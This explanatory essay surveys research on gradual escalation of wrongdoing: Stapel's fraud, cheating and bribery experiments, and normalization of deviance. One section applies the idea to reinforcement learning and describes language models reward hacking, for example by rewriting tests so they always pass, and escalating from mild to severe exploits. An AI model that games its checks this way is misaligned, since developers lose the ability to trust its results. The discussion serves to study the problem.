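# How Misconduct Escalates by Small Steps: Slippery Slopes, the Normalization of Deviance, and Reinforcement Learning

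## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Many people believe that serious wrongdoing begins with small lapses, as when an embezzler starts by borrowing from petty cash or a skipped inspection leads to an accident. Psychologists have tested this idea in laboratory experiments in which people can cheat for money. Sociologists have looked for it in the records of organizations where breaking rules became routine. AI researchers now ask whether rewarding a language model for minor misbehavior during training could lead to worse misbehavior. All three groups describe the process as a slope or a staircase, but they do not all mean the same thing by it, and people often treat evidence for one version as evidence for another.

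The Dutch social psychologist Diederik Stapel described in a memoir how his misconduct escalated. *How Diederik Stapel Became A Science Fraud*, by the blogger Neuroskeptic, quotes the passage about the first faked numbers. After years of using "grey" methods to improve his results, Stapel was alone in his office at the University of Groningen when he changed a 2 into a 4 in a data file, then a 3 into a 5. He undid the changes, checked that the door was still closed, and made them again. Later he made up whole data sets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Derailed*, a review of the memoir, reports that he did this at home in the late evening, typing in numbers row by row and altering them until the analyses came out as planned. Tilburg University, his last employer, dismissed him in 2011, and three committees reviewed all his publications. The University of Groningen's *Stapel fraud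 case a catalyst for integrity discussion* (2012) reports that they found definite fraud in 55 publications and indications of it in 11 older ones.

The evidence that Stapel's misconduct escalated step by step is largely his own account. The earliest fraud that the committees could confirm dates from 2004, according to Univers' *Levelt* (2012), while the oldest suspect publication dates from 1996, when he still worked in Amsterdam. The Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees' *Falende wetenschap* (2012), the final report on the case, includes his response through a lawyer, in which he admitted sloppy work and presenting data in the best light but said he remembered no fraud from his Amsterdam years. The committee for that period had no original data left to examine, so it relied on statistically improbable results, which it did not claim were legal proof. If Stapel remembers correctly, sloppy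 research came before fabrication. But if the statistical suspicion is correct, he was faking results from about the time of his doctorate, long before he changed the 2.

### Three claims in one story

Suppose the memoir has the order right. A reader could still draw three different conclusions from it.

The most modest version of the claim is that when someone repeatedly does wrong, the later acts are larger than the earlier ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* quotes an interview in which the financier Bernie Madoff said of his own fraud that it starts with "a few hundred, a few thousand" and snowballs. Because this version is about a sequence in time, a dated list of someone's misdeeds is enough to check it.

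A bolder conclusion is that Stapel would not have invented a data set if he had not first altered a digit. Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015), in *The slippery slope*, gave this idea its usual name in psychology, the slippery-slope effect: people are more likely to commit a severe wrong when they reach it through a series of smaller ones than when the chance comes all at once. A list of someone's misdeeds cannot establish this, because the claim depends on what the same person would have done without the smaller wrongs. Welsh and colleagues explain the effect by moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the justifications that let people do wrong without blaming themselves. Lisa Ordóñez gave examples to UNC Kenan-Flagler, a business school: "No one got hurt" or "Everyone does it." Someone who has used such an excuse for a small theft can use it again for a slightly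 larger one.

The remaining conclusion is that people's judgment of what counts as wrong shifts. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, quotes a soldier on the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. On her first day, she was shocked to see a naked prisoner with underwear on his head. The next day she saw something worse, and what she had seen the day before no longer seemed so bad. She is only watching in the passage, which suggests that a person's standard can shift even when their own conduct stays the same.

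These claims can be true or false separately. A bookkeeper who steals 100 dollars and then 1,000 dollars to hide the first theft has moved on to a worse act, yet she may think theft is as wrong as she always did. An office worker may stop minding padded expense claims without ever padding one. *Procrastination and Obedience*, by the economist Akerlof, traces self-destructive habits and unquestioning obedience to repeated small decisions, each only slightly different from the person's best choice. On that account, a lot of harm can build up even if no single decision looks far from the best choice.

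### Arguments about slopes, and groups on slopes

The behavioral claim shares its name with the slippery-slope argument, in which someone opposes a modest step on the grounds that it will lead to a bad one. Logicians call the argument a fallacy when the speaker gives no reason to expect the later step. Lawyers take it more seriously. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the law professor Volokh (2003) says a slope exists wherever decision A, which a person may like, materially raises the chance that other people will bring about decision B, which that person opposes. His running example is gun registration leading to gun confiscation. Registration might change what people think about owning guns. It might also tell the police which houses to search, which would make confiscation cheaper without changing anyone's sense of right and wrong.

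So the legal version concerns a chain of decisions by different people, and A need not be wrong. Volokh also says that it should not matter to the person deciding on A whether B would come through short steps or one sharp change, but the slippery-slope effect in psychology is specifically about that difference. The two versions are closest in *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes (Reposted)*, where Volokh uses the parable of the frog in slowly heated water to discuss how people resist the outright removal of a right but may let it erode. The versions also differ in the role of justification. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, an article on rules and slippery slopes, points out that actions in law, ethics and public policy usually require a justification. A judge who accepts a reason for A may then have to explain why the same reason does not cover B, whereas a thief does not have to justify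 his thefts to anyone, except perhaps himself.

Organizations can also slide into misconduct. The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "normalization of deviance" for the way a group comes to accept as normal what its own standards once counted as deviant. She developed the idea from NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, stress that this can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. The people who approved the launch sincerely believed it was safe, whereas Stapel kept looking at the door, which suggests he knew he was doing something wrong.

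The causes of escalation in groups also differ from those in individuals. Barkett and colleagues list pressure to produce, false assurance from earlier successes, outside oversight that loses its independence, and "structural secrecy," in which the division of labor and the chain of reporting keep safety information from the people who need it. Structural secrecy does not arise when a person cheats alone. False assurance often comes from near misses, events that could have ended in disaster but did not, partly by luck. A group that counts a near miss as a success becomes more confident because of evidence that should have worried it. A group's practice can also outlast the people who began it, so newcomers adopt as routine something they never saw anyone debate. Further evidence is therefore needed to apply laboratory results about individual cheats to organizations, or findings about organizations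 to individuals.

### A fixed standard and a moving one

A small example shows what the slippery-slope effect requires. One person refuses any theft above 5 dollars. Another refuses any theft more than 2 dollars larger than their last, starting from zero. Both get the chance to steal 2 dollars, then 4, then 6, then 8. On a separate occasion, with no earlier thefts, both get the chance to steal 8 dollars at once.

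| Chance to steal | Fixed standard: never above $5 | Moving standard: never more than $2 above the last theft |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | takes it | takes it |
| $4 | takes it | takes it |
| $6 | refuses | takes it |
| $8 | refuses | takes it |
| $8 at once, with no earlier theft | refuses | refuses |

The person with the fixed standard gives the same answer to 8 dollars whether or not smaller amounts came before it. The person with the moving standard refuses 8 dollars when it comes first but takes it after 2, 4 and 6.

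The thefts of the person with the fixed standard also grow, from 2 dollars to 4, though nothing about the person has changed. How far the person with the moving standard goes depends on the spacing of the steps. If the series runs 2, 4, 8, without the 6-dollar step, this person stops at 4, because the next acceptable theft is 6 and that option is missing.

### Why growth over time proves little

A third person refuses any theft above 10 dollars and never changes that limit. In the series 2, 4, 6, 8, this person takes every amount, as the person with the moving standard does. Somebody who saw only the series could not tell whether the earlier thefts had changed the person or the person had been willing to steal 8 dollars all along. Real careers in wrongdoing come to light as series of this kind, and at least three ordinary explanations other than a slippery slope could account for them.

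A person's thefts can grow over a career because her opportunities grow, even if her honesty hasn't changed. A clerk can take stamps, and twenty years later, as head of finance, she can take the pension fund.

People also learn that nobody catches them. "Nobody ever checked my work," Stapel writes in his memoir, in the Association for Psychological Science's translation. Someone who at first held back only for fear of being caught will take more once they believe the risk is small, even if their view of what is wrong hasn't changed.

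The average offense can also grow because the people who were willing to commit large offenses from the start are the ones who continue. Suppose nine employees steal 5 dollars once and stop, while a tenth steals 50 dollars every month. The average amount per theft is 9.50 dollars in the first month and 50 dollars in the second, more than five times as much, though none of the ten has become worse. This problem is especially serious in investigations of famous frauds, because investigators start with the person who ended badly and work backwards. They nearly always find smaller offenses along the way, but nobody investigates the much larger number of people who committed the same small offenses and went no further.

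### The gradual-abrupt comparison

The better test follows the design in the last row of the table. An experimenter randomly assigns people to a gradual or an abrupt condition. The opportunity to do wrong grows in steps in the gradual condition, while in the abrupt condition it appears at full size, either from the start or after rounds that offer nothing to gain. The experimenter then counts how many people in each condition commit the same severe act.

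In a hypothetical experiment, each condition has 100 people, of whom 60 have a fixed limit of 5 dollars, 10 have a fixed limit of 10 dollars, and 30 have the moving standard. In the gradual condition, 40 people steal 8 dollars, and an observer who saw only that condition might report that all 40 were on a slippery slope. But 10 people also steal 8 dollars in the abrupt condition. The difference, 30, is the number of people who stole that much because the opportunities grew gradually. Larger opportunities cannot explain the difference, because the final opportunity is the same size in both conditions. Random assignment also makes people who were willing all along equally likely to be in either condition.

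The effect of learning that nobody checks is harder to remove. By the time the largest sum arrives, a person in the gradual condition may have cheated twice without consequence, while a person in the abrupt condition has not had that experience. Welsh and colleagues partly addressed this by adding a third group. In one of their experiments, described by the Association for Psychological Science, students solved problems in three rounds and paid themselves for correct answers. The gradual group earned $0.25 per answer, then $1, then $2.50. The abrupt group earned nothing in the first two rounds and $2.50 in the last. The third group earned $2.50 throughout, so its members could learn as early as anyone that cheating went unpunished. If the gradual group still cheats more than the third group in the last round, learning that nobody checks is a poor explanation for the difference.

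The comparison can also come out the other way, with small thefts preventing a large one. A person who allows herself 8 dollars of theft in total will take 8 dollars if offered it at once. If she is offered 2, 4, 6 and 8 dollars in turn, she will take the 2 and the 4 and refuse the rest, because either would put her over her allowance. Something like this may happen with bribes. In *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*, Jacobs reports on experiments by Nils Köbis and colleagues in which players were more likely to offer a severe bribe when the option came abruptly. The researchers suggest that each further corrupt act threatens a person's self-image again, so one big act may be easier to justify than two. If a population holds as many people with an allowance as people with a moving standard, the two conditions will show no difference, even though both effects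 are real.

### The same question about language models

A language model produces text piece by piece, drawing each piece from a set of probabilities. These probabilities determine how likely each possible response is, and researchers call the model, viewed this way, a policy. Reinforcement learning changes the policy by trial and scoring. The developer sets a task, such as a programming problem, and the model makes many complete attempts at it, called rollouts. A scoring program, or sometimes another model, gives each rollout a number called the reward. An algorithm then performs an update, adjusting the model's internal numerical values to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable and responses like the low-scoring ones less probable. The cycle then repeats with the changed policy.

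If the developer rewards a program for passing a set of tests, a rollout that repairs the faulty code and one that rewrites the tests so that they always pass may earn the same reward, and the update will then strengthen both. The second rollout is an example of reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, without doing what the developer intended. However, the update can only strengthen what appears in the rollouts, so it can't strengthen a trick that never appears in them, even if that trick would earn full marks.

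A severe misbehavior may be so improbable at the start of training that it practically never appears in a rollout, while a mild one appears now and then and earns reward. The stepwise widening hypothesis is that rewarding the mild misbehavior raises the probability of the severe one until it, too, appears, earns reward and grows stronger. This resembles the person with the moving standard, who gets to 8 dollars only after 6. Emergent misalignment, in which a model misbehaves broadly after training on a narrow kind of bad behavior, is different because it could happen in one jump, with no intermediate steps that earn reward. Stepwise widening also doesn't require anything like an excuse or a guilty conscience, so experiments on human cheats cannot settle whether it happens, though their design can be adapted to test it. An experimenter could train one copy of a model where the mild exploit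 is available first and another where only the severe one is available, then count how often each copy ends up producing the severe one.

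## Experiments on people's own wrongdoing

Psychologists studied escalation by small steps long before they applied the idea to cheating. In a 1966 paper, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser described telephoning women in Palo Alto, California, with a large request, which was to let a team of five or six men spend two hours in the house listing the household products. About 22 percent of the women who got only this call agreed, compared with about 53 percent of those who had answered a few questions about soap three days earlier. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect.

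The comparison resembles the one between gradual and abrupt conditions, and the small first request clearly made women more likely to agree to the larger one. But a woman who agreed to let strangers count the soap in her home was not doing anything wrong. Freedman and Fraser suggested that someone who helps once comes to see herself as a person who helps. A thief has good reason to avoid seeing himself as a person who steals, so the effect might not carry over to theft.

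Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which he began at Yale in the early 1960s, did involve apparent harm. An experimenter told each participant to give a man in another room an electric shock for every wrong answer, 15 volts stronger each time, up to 450 volts. Participants did not know the shocks were fake. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 men continued to 450 volts. In a review of research on slippery slopes, *Do Not Commit Evil Even if It is Small*, Ou, Sun and colleagues (2019) cite the psychologist Jerry Burger's later argument that the small increments were one reason so many people obeyed. They add that more people might have refused a sudden jump to a lethal level. Milgram's standard procedure can't confirm this, because the voltage rose gradually for every participant and no comparison group was told to start at a high level. Perhaps many of the 26 would have obeyed an insistent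 experimenter at 450 volts even without the gradual increases.

### Cheating for rising pay

Welsh, Ordóñez, Snyder and Christian made the missing comparison for cheating. They ran four experiments with three tasks, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *The slippery slope is all downhill*.

In the experiment with three rounds of paid problems, the 73 college students looked for pairs of numbers that add up to 10. They checked their own work against an answer sheet, took their pay from an envelope and threw their worksheets away. A coded number on the papers let the researchers match each discarded worksheet to the student's claim. The Association for Psychological Science reports that the gradual group cheated at about twice the rate of both the abrupt group and the group that earned $2.50 per answer in every round.

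That counts against the explanation that people learned nobody was checking, though the constant-pay group isn't a perfect control. Its members had already had two chances to steal at the full rate, so anyone with a limit on how much they would steal might have reached it by the last round. The abrupt group had not come any closer to such a limit, but it also had no experience of getting away with stealing. The two comparisons would therefore need different alternative explanations, which seems strained but is possible. Chance is a more serious worry, because the study had only 73 people, roughly 24 in each of three groups.

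 With 73 people in three groups, roughly 24 in each, chance is the more serious worry.

Another of the four experiments used a perception task. Dots flash on both sides of a line, and the participant reports which side has more. One side pays better whether or not the answer is right, so a person can earn more by misreporting. The task ran for 50 rounds with 92 people. Chances to profit by misreporting increased over the rounds in the gradual condition and appeared only in the last five rounds in the abrupt condition. Reeck and Ariely, in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions* (2025), reanalyzed the data and counted the people who gave the better-paid wrong answer in every one of those last five rounds. They found 26.1 percent in the gradual condition and 6.5 percent in the abrupt condition. If the two groups were equal in size, that is 12 people against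 3. A fourth experiment with 207 people gave the same result.

The criterion for being counted was stricter for the abrupt group. People in that group qualified only if they lied at the first temptation and never wavered afterwards, whereas people in the gradual group could hesitate in earlier rounds and still qualify. Some of the gap may therefore come from practice with the task.

### Did excuses cause the cheating?

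Welsh and colleagues proposed that gradual offers increase cheating by increasing moral disengagement. To test this, they interrupted the dots task just before the last five rounds and asked people how much they agreed with four excuses. One was "Selecting the side with fewer dots is okay as long as you tried." Another was based on how grossly other people misrepresent themselves. People in the gradual condition agreed more with the excuses, and people who agreed more also cheated more at the end.

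Reeck and Ariely found the same link when they used their own all-or-nothing measure of cheating. They estimated the effect through moral disengagement at 0.47, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.02 to 1.22, which only just excludes zero.

The timing of the questions is a bigger problem than the width of the interval. By the time they appeared, people in the gradual condition had already had many chances to cheat, and everyone whom Reeck and Ariely counted had started an unbroken run of better-paid answers before the interruption. The excuses may have made further cheating easier, as Welsh and colleagues argue. But people who have just cheated have more to excuse, so the excuses may instead have followed from cheating that would have continued without them. Random assignment cannot settle this, because the experimenters controlled which condition people were in but not how much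 they excused their behavior.

Welsh and colleagues also tried to interrupt the process by putting some participants into a "prevention focus," a state of watchfulness about what could go wrong. These participants completed words such as "secure" and "vigilance," wrote down an outcome they strongly wanted to avoid, and described how they would avoid it. They then cheated less in the final period, and the slippery-slope effect shrank. This is good evidence that the effect depends on a person's state of mind, but weaker evidence about the role of excuses, because people who have just been thinking about bad outcomes may worry more about getting caught.

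### Lies that grow when the opportunities do not

Neil Garrett, Stephanie Lazzaro, Dan Ariely and Tali Sharot (2016) looked for escalation when the temptation did not rise on a schedule. Participants acted as advisors, each of whom saw a clear picture of a jar of pennies and sent an estimate of its contents to a partner who saw only a blurry one. In one block of trials, an overestimate earned the advisor more at the partner's expense. In another it benefited both, and in a third it benefited the partner and cost the advisor money. Participants could also earn a reward for an accurate estimate, which, according to Ou and colleagues, let the researchers tell lies from honest mistakes.

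Lies that benefited the advisor grew over the trials. Reeck and Ariely later analyzed the 25 advisors who did the task in a brain scanner. By the end of the block, 52 percent were lying without a break when lying helped them and hurt the partner, 72 percent when it helped both, and 8 percent when it hurt the advisor. In a group this small, the difference between 52 and 72 percent could easily be chance, but the drop to 8 percent is too large to be chance.

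This experiment rules out two common explanations for why dishonesty grows over a career. The opportunities did not get larger, and the same people took part throughout, so departures by more honest people could not have raised the average dishonesty. Learning could still explain the increase, since an advisor who exaggerates a little and meets no objection finds out that he can probably exaggerate more. The experiment also had no abrupt condition, so nobody can say how large the last lies would have been without the earlier ones.

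Garrett and colleagues proposed emotional adaptation, the weakening of a feeling with repetition, as an explanation. On this account, a first lie feels bad, but the discomfort that would have held back the next one fades. Their evidence came from the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion. *Amygdala Represents Diverse Forms of Intangible Knowledge*, a review of research on the region, reports that in their study, activity in the amygdala and the anterior insula fell as self-serving dishonesty continued. A larger fall in amygdala activity from one trial to the next predicted a larger increase in dishonesty on the following trial.

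The measurements are of brain activity, and any change in feeling is inferred from them. The same review suggests instead that the amygdala encodes something like a moral standard, which weakens. It also cites two meta-analyses in which moral tasks activated a whole network of brain regions. A falling signal could reflect less guilt, a weaker standard or less fear of discovery. The distinction matters because someone who has stopped fearing discovery might become honest again when audited.

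### Bribes and the steep cliff

In four experiments reported in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues (2017) found the opposite of what Welsh and colleagues had found. Their participants played the head of a construction company bidding against a competitor for a contract worth $120,000. In each of five rounds, both companies could bid up to $50,000. The higher bid won the whole contract, and equal bids split it.

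Under these rules, a player nearly always earns more by bidding a little above a competitor who is below the limit, since an extra $10,000 can win the whole contract instead of half. Two sensible players will therefore both bid $50,000 and get $60,000 each. A player who bribes the official to break ties in his favor gets $120,000 for the same bid.

In the abrupt condition, players could offer a severe bribe at once by inviting the official on a private vacation, which secured the advantage in all later rounds. In the gradual condition, they could first invite the official to a banquet, for a smaller advantage, and then move up to the vacation. Both routes cost the same in total. Scientific American's *Leaping into Corruption*, which two of the researchers co-wrote, puts the smaller advantage at half of later ties, while the Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity”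 to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up* puts it at a quarter of later rounds.

Jacobs reports that among the 86 students in the first experiment, the odds of severe bribery were 4.82 times higher in the abrupt condition than in the gradual one. Odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who did not, so this does not mean 4.82 times as many people bribed. If 20 out of 100 people had offered the vacation in the gradual condition, for example, about 55 out of 100 would have done so in the abrupt one.

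The other three experiments tested whether the result depended on details of the game:

- The second was a larger online version with an added condition, in which the second bribe was milder than the first.
- In the third, players earned real money in proportion to their winning bids.
- In the fourth, real people took all the roles, including those that a computer had played before, and the stakes were higher.

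In all four experiments, severe bribery was more common in the abrupt condition, and participants rated it as less moral than mild bribery. Those who went straight to severe bribery therefore knew it was worse. Köbis and colleagues report that neither the payoffs nor these moral ratings could explain the difference between the conditions.

### Why one large bribe might be easier than two

Part of the difference may come from the structure of the game. *Who Doesn't?* reports that in earlier experiments with the same kind of game, only participants who took the milder corrupt step faced the severe choice. The gradual condition of 2017 seems to have worked the same way, since the vacation extended an advantage gained through the banquet. If so, players in that condition had to choose corruption twice, rather than once as in the abrupt condition.

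The extra chance to refuse in the gradual condition could produce a large gap even if the first bribe had no effect on anyone. Suppose each person has a 26 percent chance of taking any opportunity to bribe and decides afresh each time. In the abrupt condition, 26 people out of 100 offer the vacation. In the gradual condition, 26 offer the banquet, and about 7 of those go on to offer the vacation. The odds of offering the vacation are then nearly five times as high in the abrupt condition, close to what Köbis and colleagues found. Real people are more consistent than this, and those who offer a banquet are probably more willing than average to offer a vacation, which would narrow the gap. The extra chance to refuse is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but it could explain much of it.

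Köbis and colleagues prefer the explanation that a second corrupt act threatens a person's self-image again. In *Scientific American*, they and their co-author also suggest that a golden opportunity may make people feel they are finally getting what they deserve.

A small calculation shows how the self-image explanation can be true alongside the slippery-slope effect. Let an act's discomfort have two parts. One is a fixed amount, *k*, for doing anything recognizably wrong. The other is the square of the jump in severity from the last act, so that large jumps hurt disproportionately. If the banquet has severity 1 and the vacation severity 2, the two routes cost:

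- abrupt: *k* + 2² = *k* + 4
- gradual: (*k* + 1²) + (*k* + 1²) = 2*k* + 2

The gradual route is easier when *k* is below 2, and the abrupt route is easier when *k* is above 2. With *k* at 0.5, the total is 3 for the gradual route and 4.5 for the abrupt one. With *k* at 4, the totals are 10 and 8. Nobody has measured these quantities, and the squared term is only one way to express a dislike of large jumps. Still, a difference in *k* might explain why the experiments differ. A wrong answer about dots shown briefly on a screen can pass for a mistake, so *k* should be smaller there than when someone invites an official to a banquet to win a contract, which can't be passed off that way.

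Speed is another possible explanation. Köbis told the Association for Psychological Science that people may be especially reluctant to repeat a corrupt act when the decisions come in rapid succession. But decisions follow each other even faster in the dots task, where the gradual condition produced more cheating, so speed alone does not create a cliff. It might still matter for acts that people recognize as corrupt. Köbis's remark implies that people would repeat a bribe more readily after a longer pause, but Reeck and Ariely suggest that longer gaps between temptations could weaken escalation, because people would find it easier to see each lapse as a single event. An experiment with a week between the banquet and the vacation could help decide between these views.

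### When cheating becomes continuous

Most of these experiments measure how much people cheat at the end of a series. Reeck and Ariely asked whether some people stop deciding case by case and cheat every time. They call a person a continuous cheater if he gives the better-paid answer in every one of the last tenth of the trials in which honesty costs money, and in all the other trials that fall between them.

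In Reeck and Ariely's first experiment, 36 students judged 100 patterns of dots without pay and then 100 more for pay, earning 5 cents for choosing one side and half a cent for the other. Nineteen students (52.8 percent) became continuous cheaters, some as early as the third trial and some as late as the 89th. On trials where the better-paid answer was false, their average response time fell from 0.66 seconds before the switch to 0.39 seconds after it. Reeck and Ariely take this as a sign of moral disengagement. The faster responses at least suggest that people had stopped looking closely at the dots, which they could do once they had chosen an answer, whether or not they felt guilty.

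The definition also includes people whose behavior may never have changed. In this experiment, the last tenth contains about five tempting trials. Someone who lies 80 percent of the time throughout has about a one-in-three chance of lying on all five, and would then appear to have switched to continuous cheating. Some participants in the later experiments gave the better-paid answer from the first trial onward, so they had no initial honest period. The evidence on who becomes a continuous cheater is mixed. In the first experiment, the eventual continuous cheaters had lied about as often as everyone else before they switched (29.3 percent against 23.2 percent). In the second, with 78 students, they had lied far more often (46.8 percent against 17.8 percent), which suggests that many of them were more willing to lie from the start.

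In an experiment with 79 people, Reeck and Ariely varied the information on the screen. Among participants who saw their total earnings after each trial, 45.0 percent became continuous cheaters. The share was 10.3 percent among those who saw how many times they had answered "left" and "right," which made a lopsided pattern hard to overlook. Because Reeck and Ariely assigned the displays, this difference is better evidence of a cause than the response times are. It also fits the idea that recognizing an act as wrong deters people by a fixed amount, because a visible tally makes it harder to treat each false answer as a slip.

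Afterwards, the continuous cheaters rated their own conduct as less ethical than other participants rated theirs. Both groups judged continuous cheating about equally inappropriate when Reeck and Ariely described it to them. So the cheaters' behavior had changed, or had been bad all along, without much change in their view of what is wrong. The continuous cheaters did expect to feel less ashamed than the others if they took a ream of paper from work, which suggests some shift. But that was one difference among many comparisons, and they might have given the same answer before the experiment.

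Reeck and Ariely also paused their second experiment before the last round and let participants switch to equal pay for both answers. Switching removed any reason to lie but guaranteed only $2.50, less than the $3.20 that even a fully honest person could earn under the old scheme. More than half switched, including 5 of the 15 continuous cheaters, and those who switched stopped favoring one side. This shows that continuous cheating can be reversed when the incentive is removed. It is less clear whether the pause itself made anyone more honest, since participants chose their own payment scheme.

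Grievance may make misconduct escalate faster. Reeck and Ariely re-analyzed an experiment by Eesha Sharma and colleagues in which 89 people played a rigged slot machine before each of four rounds of the dots task. Some won $2.50 every time, and others lost $2.50 every time.

| Round | Continuous cheaters among winners | Continuous cheaters among losers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.0% | 38.3% |
| 2 | 26.2% | 53.2% |
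| 3 | 23.8% | 55.3% |
| 4 | 26.2% | 66.0% |

Each round gave the losers another loss to be angry about, so growing anger could also explain the rise in their column that looks like a slippery slope. The winners had just as many chances to practice cheating, but their numbers barely rose after the second round, so practice alone seems a poor explanation for the losers' increase.

### The end of a series, and good deeds that offset bad ones

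Daniel Effron, Christopher Bryan and Keith Murnighan (2015) found another way cheating can rise over time. People in their experiments were more likely to cheat, and cheated more, when they believed they had their last opportunity. According to Reeck and Ariely's description of the work, the most likely reason was that people wanted to avoid regretting a missed chance. Effron and colleagues thought the effect might be limited to series of fewer than about 20 opportunities.

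If an experiment tracks the same people without a comparison group, and they know when the series will end, a late burst of cheating may look like a slippery slope even though the earlier acts did not cause it. The gradual-abrupt comparison is less vulnerable to this error because both groups reach the same last round. Regret could still distort it if one group feels it has missed more chances to cheat than the other.

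Research on moral licensing and moral cleansing predicts a different pattern from a slippery slope. In cleansing, a person who has done something bad tries to make up for it, so a small theft would make the next one less likely. In licensing, a person who has done something good feels freer to do something bad, which could help to produce a cliff. A bidder who has played fairly for several rounds may feel entitled to one large exception, whereas a bidder who has already paid for a banquet has no clean record to justify one.

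Reeck and Ariely point out that much of this research examines only two successive events. This can show that one act influences the next, but not whether the influence grows, fades or changes direction over a longer series. A person could make amends after the first lie, stop bothering after the fifth and lie without thinking after the twentieth. Researchers would observe cleansing if they stopped after two decisions, but continuous cheating if they ran 100 trials.

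### Which designs produce a slope and which a cliff

Most of the replications described so far come from the teams that made the original claims. Welsh and colleagues and Köbis and colleagues each repeated their own main result, and Reeck and Ariely's analysis of the Welsh data uses the original participants. Ou and colleagues cite two other studies that offer some support. In a 2011 experiment by Chen Yinfei and Mao Ning, business decision-makers' unethical conduct worsened gradually. In a study of Chinese listed companies from 2000 to 2007, firms that had broken disclosure rules before were more likely to do so again, but this could reflect either a slippery slope or a lasting difference between honest and dishonest firms. The Association for Psychological Science's *Crimes and misdemeanors* calls the evidence for a slippery slope mixed, which is reasonable. But the two main sets of experiments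 disagree in a fairly systematic way, because their designs differ at several points.

| Feature | Paid problems (Welsh and colleagues) | Dots (Welsh and colleagues) | Bribery (Köbis and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What increased | Pay per answer | Number of chances to lie | Size of the bribe |
| Who reached the final chance | Everyone | Everyone | Apparently only those who gave the smaller bribe |
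| Could the act pass for a mistake? | To some extent | Easily | No |
| Condition with more severe wrongdoing | Gradual | Gradual | Abrupt |

On this evidence, a slippery slope is most likely when each act is small, easy to excuse and immediately rewarding, and when refusing early does not remove the later temptation. Padding an expense report every month is an example. A cliff, or sudden jump to serious misconduct, is more likely when every step is a separate, recognizable wrong and a person must take the smaller one to reach the larger. For example, someone who wants to bribe an official only once may prefer to go straight to a large bribe.

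These features vary together across the experiments, so nobody can yet say which matters most. The extra chance to refuse would be the easiest to isolate. Researchers could rerun the bribery game and offer the vacation to everyone in the gradual condition, including players who had declined the banquet. If severe bribery then became as common as in the abrupt condition, much of the original difference between the conditions would be due to excluding the players who declined the banquet. If it stayed rare even among players who had given the banquet, giving the first bribe would probably make it harder to give the second.

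## Experiments on how people come to accept deviance

Most misconduct in an organization depends on people who do not commit it themselves, such as an auditor who signs the accounts or a supervisor who approves one more exception. Psychologists have tested whether such people judge a wrong more leniently after seeing smaller or similar ones, and whether they judge a dangerous decision more favorably after it ends well by luck.

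### Approving estimates that drift upward

*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) compared gradual and abrupt change in experiments on people who approve other people's claims. Gino and Bazerman called their result the slippery-slope effect six years before Welsh and colleagues used the term for people's own cheating. Bazerman no longer stands by the paper, so its results should be treated with more caution than their size suggests.

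Participants saw photographs of a jar of pennies, each with an estimate of the money inside, and decided whether to approve the estimate. To approve it, they signed a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10 percent of the true amount. The jar always held about $10. In the abrupt condition, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and jumped to about $14 in the eleventh. In the gradual condition, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached the same $14. Both groups then saw identical estimates through round 16.

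Approvers had a financial incentive to overlook bad estimates. They earned 4 percent of every estimate they approved, but a computer checked one decision in ten and charged them $5 if they had approved an estimate that was too far off. Approving $14 therefore earned them 56 cents against an average penalty of 50 cents, an expected gain of only 6 cents. Nobody received feedback until the end, so people in the gradual condition could not have learned that they were avoiding penalties.

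| Study | Participants | Approvers' pay | Approved in gradual condition | Approved in abrupt condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | Share of approved estimates, with a possible penalty | 52% | 24% |
| 2 (rounds 11 and 12 only) | 74 | Same | 43% | 12% |
| 3, with incentives | 73 | Same | 56% | 32% |
| 3, without incentives | 75 | Fixed fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | $1 for each correct decision | 19% | 3% |

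In the first study, 3 percent of the abrupt group approved the first $14 estimate and 37 percent approved the last one, although the estimates had stayed at the same level. Gino and Bazerman suggest that these participants either got used to the exaggeration or began to doubt their own perception.

Participants could plausibly have doubted their own judgment, because the estimate printed under a jar is also evidence of how much the jar holds. The second study tested this by asking participants for their own estimates in the last four rounds. The average was $11.14 in the gradual group and $10.23 in the abrupt group. The gradual group did believe the jars held more, but the difference was too small to make its approvals honest on average, since someone who thinks a jar holds $11.14 should reject any estimate above about $12.25.

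The fourth study paid participants only for accuracy, and the gradual group still approved more of the inflated estimates. Since approving a false figure earned them less, they had probably misjudged the jar, which would make part of the effect a factual mistake rather than tolerance of a known wrong. A reference figure would help an auditor who has lost track of what the accounts should look like, but an auditor who knowingly signs false accounts needs a reason to refuse.

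Gino and Bazerman attributed part of the effect to implicit biases, by which they meant mental processes that operate without awareness or intention. In the third study, the gradual group took an average of 5.63 seconds per decision and the abrupt group 7.38. Participants also completed 12 word fragments, some of which could become either "fraud" or a harmless word such as "fruit." The abrupt group produced an average of 1.34 words related to wrongdoing, and the gradual group 0.96. The ethical question may never have occurred to many people in the gradual group, but a sudden $4 jump is surprising whether or not it is wrong, and surprise alone could have slowed people down and made them think of fraud.

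### Who had the data

Researchers who published with Francesca Gino record where their joint data came from on the website Many Co-Authors, which lists her as involved in collecting the data for all four studies. Her co-author never had the raw data and lacks the data needed to reproduce the results.

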